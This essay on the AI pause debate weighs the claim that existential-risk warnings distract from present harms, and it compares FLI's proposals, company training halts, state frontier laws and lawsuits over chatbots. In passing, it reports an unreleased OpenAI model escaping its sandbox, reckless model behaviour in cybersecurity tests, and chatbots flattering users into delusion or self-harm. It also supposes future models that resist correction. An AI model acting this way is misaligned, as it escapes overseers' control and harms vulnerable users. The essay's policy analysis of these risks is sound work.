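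US state AI committees, by comparison, hardly discussed existential risk. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied the 18 reports these committees had published. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports and misinformation in 44%. None discussed the risk of AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, which 48% of the research papers in their comparison mentioned.

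The committees still gave more weight to benefits than to risks, and industry appeared to have the most influence. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups. Executives can evidently dominate a discussion in which nobody mentions rogue AI. Warnings of extinction might make that dominance worse, so this does not refute Nature's second mechanism.

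Congress has continued to hold hearings on present harms. In September 2025, Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, testified for the American Psychological Association to a Senate subcommittee about chatbots' effects on young people. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law in its selective federal tracker, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

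Congress may now be paying more attention to existential risk. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports proposals from both sides of politics amid concern that developers are losing control of their most advanced models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the senator's plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a renewed demand for a pause. If existential risk does crowd out other subjects in Congress, the effect should be easier to detect now than in 2023. It will still be hard to count which hearings concern existential risk and which concern present harms, because the two overlap. LaCasse traces the new concern to recent cyber incidents, and a hearing about an AI system that broke into a company's network is about both a present harm and a possible loss of control.

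### The argument taken apart

Torben Swoboda and six co-authors, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy discussions, lets companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from today's real harms. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for FLI, which is a reason to check their reasoning carefully.

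They accept that investment rose, with funding for generative AI nearly octupling from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. That is the simpler explanation, though the warnings could also have played a smaller part. They also accept that executives are prominent, and attribute this to the power and resources the executives already had. They point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy discussions while playing down risks. The state committees fit this account well.

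Their reply on how companies frame the debate is weaker. They cite Google's chief executive, who called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. An apology for an embarrassing product is little evidence of what companies say to legislators. They have better evidence on lawmaking, though it comes from one state in one year. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

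Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. Extra investment could pay for work on both kinds of danger, and rules for current systems may also reduce existential risk. They allow for some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make developers clean their training data, which could do nothing to prevent a loss of control. They conclude that the distraction claims are largely unsupported. They rely partly on Grunewald's review, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

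A critic could also give up all four effects and make a simpler argument. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in July 2023, warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and researchers from surveillance and disinformation. It argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Swoboda and colleagues' doubts about zero-sum attention apply here too, but without measurements, the distraction claim remains unproven rather than refuted for legislators and funders.

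### If the distraction were real

To return to Tegmark's comparison, if talk of climate change really did take money from road safety, the planet would still warm just as much. Likewise, evidence that warnings about AI distract from present harms would show that the warnings have a downside, but it would not change the probability of catastrophe.

Whether existential risk deserves attention and resources that could go to present harms depends on how likely it is, which Häggström considers a core issue in the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. In his account, AI ethics deals mainly with problems such as bias, deepfakes and privacy, and AI safety with whether people will keep control of far more capable systems. Both fields want AI to benefit society, but they disagree over attention and resources. If the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker is right to call existential risk a "ghost story",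 money spent on it could do more good elsewhere. But Häggström argues that efforts to silence the people working on the risk are misguided if it is real.

He places himself mostly on the safety side, and finds that ethicists are overwhelmingly the ones calling for the other camp to step back. We would expect the same if ethicists were the ones losing attention, so this doesn't show that their complaint is unfounded. He would like the safety and ethics camps to unite against accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI with as few restrictions as possible.

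The distraction claim therefore isn't enough to establish Ienca's conclusion without step 2. Even with step 2, a reader who thinks the risk is speculative but possibly large could accept that some attention has moved away from present harms and think the shift is justified.

If talk of existential risk does distract from present harms, that is mainly a reason to change how people discuss the risk. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats, which favours measures that do both. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if "safety" comes to mean only preventing future catastrophes, developers will be able to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Legislators, whatever they think of the odds of extinction, could address much of Kak's complaint about who counts as an expert by inviting more civic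 groups and fewer executives.

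## What a pause could do about present harms

If every laboratory had stopped training systems more powerful than GPT-4, GPT-4 and everything released before it would have stayed in use. By September, the pause would not have directly helped someone whom a chatbot misled or a hiring tool wrongly rejected in March 2023. This holds whatever one thinks about extinction risk, and it is the most straightforward support for step 4 of the reconstruction, that governance should target present harms.

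The indirect effects are harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute also wanted laboratories to refocus their research on making existing systems more accurate, safe and transparent, so a pause might have freed engineers to fix GPT-4. But the laboratories could equally have used the time to market it more aggressively. And if GPT-4's successor had been safer, a pause would have left users with the less safe model for longer.

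### A chatbot already on sale

Suppose a 15-year-old confides for months in a company's publicly available chatbot, and its agreeable replies deepen the teenager's despair and lead to serious harm. A training pause would not prevent this, because the company had finished training the model before the pause.

A requirement to prove safety before release, which Tegmark proposed at the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung event in April 2023, might have helped. He said nobody would let a company launch a vaccine in Germany without safety tests and official approval, yet AI companies could release whatever they wanted. He thought some people in the technology industry were trying to get governments to work out how to make AI safe, which was "completely backward from biotech". Under such a requirement, a company that could not yet prove its system safe would have to wait, and would have a strong incentive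 to find out how.

The comparison with vaccines helps show who should bear the burden of proof, but it is less helpful on what would count as proof. A vaccine has one intended use, whereas people ask a chatbot about anything. A trial could also easily miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed 1 in 100,000 users, a trial with 30,000 people would have about a 74% chance of finding no cases, yet the chatbot would harm 1,000 people among 100 million users. To have helped this teenager, the rule would also have to cover products already on the market.

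Independent auditors could test for the problem, for instance by posing as teenagers in long conversations, and repeat the test after each update. The audits would help only if someone could make the company act on the results.

Liability applies after the harm has occurred. Under the strict liability that FLI proposed, the family would not have to show that the company had been careless, though they would probably still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm, which may be difficult. Compensation cannot undo the injury, but the prospect of paying it gives the company a reason to protect the next user, even from dangers that nobody thought to test for.

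### A model its developer cannot control

If the danger comes from a future model that pursues its own goals and resists correction, rather than from the chatbot, a training pause works directly, because nobody can lose control of a model that hasn't been trained. But this protection ends with the pause, so if no one has learned to control such models by then, the pause will only have postponed the danger.

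Proof of safety before release could come too late. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running systems the company does not yet trust. To guard against that, a company would need to show that a model is safe before training it, or at least before letting it act inside the company. Outside auditors might catch the problem, but they could also miss it, as Anthropic's own checks missed the recklessness its models later showed in cybersecurity tests.

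Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so once the damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. After a real loss of control over AI, there might be no court to sue in. Liability would still be useful for smaller accidents before that.

A legislature that cared only about the teenager would therefore choose audits and liability without a pause. Concern about the uncontrollable model would be a reason to add one.

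### Gasser's alternative

Two weeks before Ienca's comment appeared, Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy at the Technical University of Munich, opposed the pause in the university's interview *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023). He granted that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful systems to always be reliable and harmless, but he thought a pause would not change that. He also thought that a worldwide moratorium would be impossible to enforce and that six months was too short to put the proposed regulations in place.

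Gasser wanted developers to advance the technology in steps and adjust the safeguards as they went. Many of the tools already existed, but it was unclear whether companies would use them. The OECD had linked its AI principles to more than 400 implementation tools, and the American standards agency NIST had published a 70-page guideline on detecting and managing bias. Gasser also wanted to ban some applications, such as autonomous weapons. He wanted risks managed over a system's whole life, with stricter requirements where the potential harm was greater. He supported independent audits, but warned that some systems change as people use them and that experts cannot foresee every effect on society. He also wanted disadvantaged groups to have a say.

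For the chatbot, this plan is better than a pause because a company can change a product within days of learning that it harms people, though that doesn't help those already harmed. For the uncontrollable model, the plan works only if early failures are small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. The incidents of 2026 met both conditions, but the next ones may not.

Gasser also mentioned that Italy's data protection authority had temporarily banned ChatGPT and opened an investigation into its developers. The authority used existing law to halt a system already in use, which shows that a pause can target present harms if it stops the systems causing them. FLI had instead asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

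### What FLI wanted to do with the time

Pause advocates replied that the halt was only part of the remedy and would give governments time to write rules. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had listed several rules in the letter, and on 12 April it detailed seven in a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The table combines the two lists. The judgements in the last column are not FLI's.

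| Measure | Where FLI proposed it | Use against present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits and certification | Both | Direct: could catch a credit-scoring system that discriminates |
| Liability for harm | Both | Direct: lets victims recover damages from developers |
| National AI agencies | Both | Direct: could record incidents such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition |
| Ways to identify synthetic media | Both | Direct: helps against fakes and voice scams |
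| Chatbot disclosure and a duty to put users' interests first | Policy paper | Direct: helps against deception and hidden advertising |
| Tracking of large-scale computing power | Both | Slight: mainly affects new training runs |
| Watermarks to trace leaked models | Both | Some: a Meta model had leaked that March |
| Public money for safety research | Both | Some: could make existing systems more reliable |
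| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | Letter | Some: could help people who lose work |

Five of the nine directly address present harms, and several resemble what the "Stochastic Parrots" authors demanded. The policy paper opens with a long list of dangers that starts with misinformation and discrimination and ends with the threat to human existence. It appeared five days before Ienca's comment, perhaps too late for him to take into account. Step 4 is therefore a fairer criticism of the letter's emphasis than of FLI's whole programme.

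But none of the five depends on a pause. FLI itself wrote that its recommendations stood whether or not the laboratories stopped. The pause would add time or, in the policy paper's phrase, "hold the moving target still".

Existing systems could still have changed during a pause. Developers had already begun to connect ChatGPT to other services through plug-ins, so that it could order food or book travel, and they could have kept adding such features without training a new model. Six months is also very little time to legislate. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. FLI conceded this point in both its FAQ and the policy paper, where it hoped only that governments could lay the foundations in time. When the six months ended, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter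 Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that "No new laws have passed". The laboratories had not paused, so we can't infer from his complaint how fast legislators would have moved during a pause.

### The race as the reason

A different defence of the pause came up in October 2023, in an argument about responsible scaling policies. Under these policies, a company promises to stop building larger models at certain levels of capability until it can meet set safety targets. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, evhub (2023), an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, complained that calls for a pause were too vague to act on. evhub argued that advocates should specify the conditions for resuming training and get companies to commit to them.

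One reply came from an account called "aaguirre", almost certainly Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, since the handle fits his name and the account has spoken for FLI elsewhere. He wrote that FLI had called for a pause because laboratories were racing to build ever larger systems without reasonable assurances of safety, not because of any particular capability or risk. Competitive pressure discourages a company from pausing alone and pushes it to resume quickly if it does. So the limits should come from outside, and training should resume only after developers have shown outsiders that it is safe.

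If the race is the reason for the pause, the case for it relies less on estimates of extinction risk. Competition can also push a company to release a chatbot before testing it with teenagers. But a ban on training larger models wouldn't end that kind of competition, and might make it worse, since companies would have to compete using their existing models. Aguirre's version is also stricter than what most readers probably took the letter to mean, since the demand that made headlines was for a six-month pause.

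### Which laboratories paused

No AI company agreed to the pause in 2023. OpenAI's spokesperson said in March that the company was not training GPT-5 at the time, so it may have met part of the letter's demand for a while without agreeing to it. By the end of May, the Future of Life Institute saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", as it wrote in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023). Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he described as locked in a "race to the bottom".

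Two companies halted some training in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its frontier training in August, after the escape that Heath describes. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports an OpenAI delay with a similar cause but dates it to September, so it may be the same halt or a second one. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model from November to at least January. He explained that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay. According to Lotz, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more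 capable ones.

These pauses differ from the one FLI had asked for because each company chose its own terms and can decide when to resume, an arrangement Aguirre had objected to. They are also shorter. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is less than a quarter of what FLI wanted. Still, Tegmark's 2023 claim that a chief executive who paused alone would be crushed by competitors now looks too pessimistic for short delays.

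Neither company took its chatbots off the market. In the month it halted training, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter guardrails and parental controls. The 15-year-old could benefit a good deal from those controls, but not from the training halt.

### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI's next major statement, released on 22 October 2025, moved further from present products. It asked for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and controllably. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

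FLI's 2023 letter set a minimum period for the pause, whereas the prohibition has no end date and would last until its conditions were met. The prohibition is narrower in scope, because a company could train models far beyond GPT-4 as long as they fell short of superintelligence. It also requires public consent and does not list regulatory measures. Stuart Russell, who signed both, said the new proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description understates the proposal, since a company could satisfy every scientist and still have to wait for public consent.

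The statement had drawn 134,015 signatures by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), over four times as many as the pause letter. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In a poll FLI released with the statement, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark's claim that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence" overstates the result, because it seems to count everyone outside the 5% who favoured unregulated development, including any who had no opinion.

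The prohibition would do even less for users of existing chatbots than the pause would. FLI has addressed harm to these users separately. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies on AI companion apps, to produce training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm.

### Frontier laws and chatbot lawsuits

American states have since acted on both kinds of danger, mostly by different means. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison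 Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws enact some of what FLI proposed in 2023, especially audits, but disclosure and incident reports fall well short of Tegmark's demand that companies prove safety first.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage self-harm. The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections and would keep adding safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the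 claims.

Court cases can cost companies far more than the fines in the frontier laws. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that similar consumer protection litigation won $942 million from Meta, over 900 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. But a company can be fined for breaking the rules even if nobody has been harmed, whereas these suits follow alleged harm.

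The suits also address both kinds of danger. Some of the states' demands would restrict the development of self-improving AI until OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. These demands, made in a case about children's safety, are close to the conditional pause that Aguirre defended.

The EU put both aims into one law, the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it bans systems that exploit people's age or disability in ways that cause significant harm, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It also makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks. FLI had lobbied for the Act to cover such models. Members of the European Parliament who worked on the Act thought the pause letter was unnecessarily alarmist, but also saw it as another sign that the subject needed political attention.

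Governments can evidently work on present harms and existential risk in the same few years, and sometimes address both in the same document. This counts against the strongest version of step 4, that they should leave existential risk aside until they have dealt with present harms. It doesn't settle the distraction claim, because nobody can observe what the same lawmakers would have done without the letter.

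The letter probably had less influence on the eight lawsuits than on any of the other measures. The lawsuits rest on consumer protection law and on complaints about a product that was already on sale when FLI published the letter.
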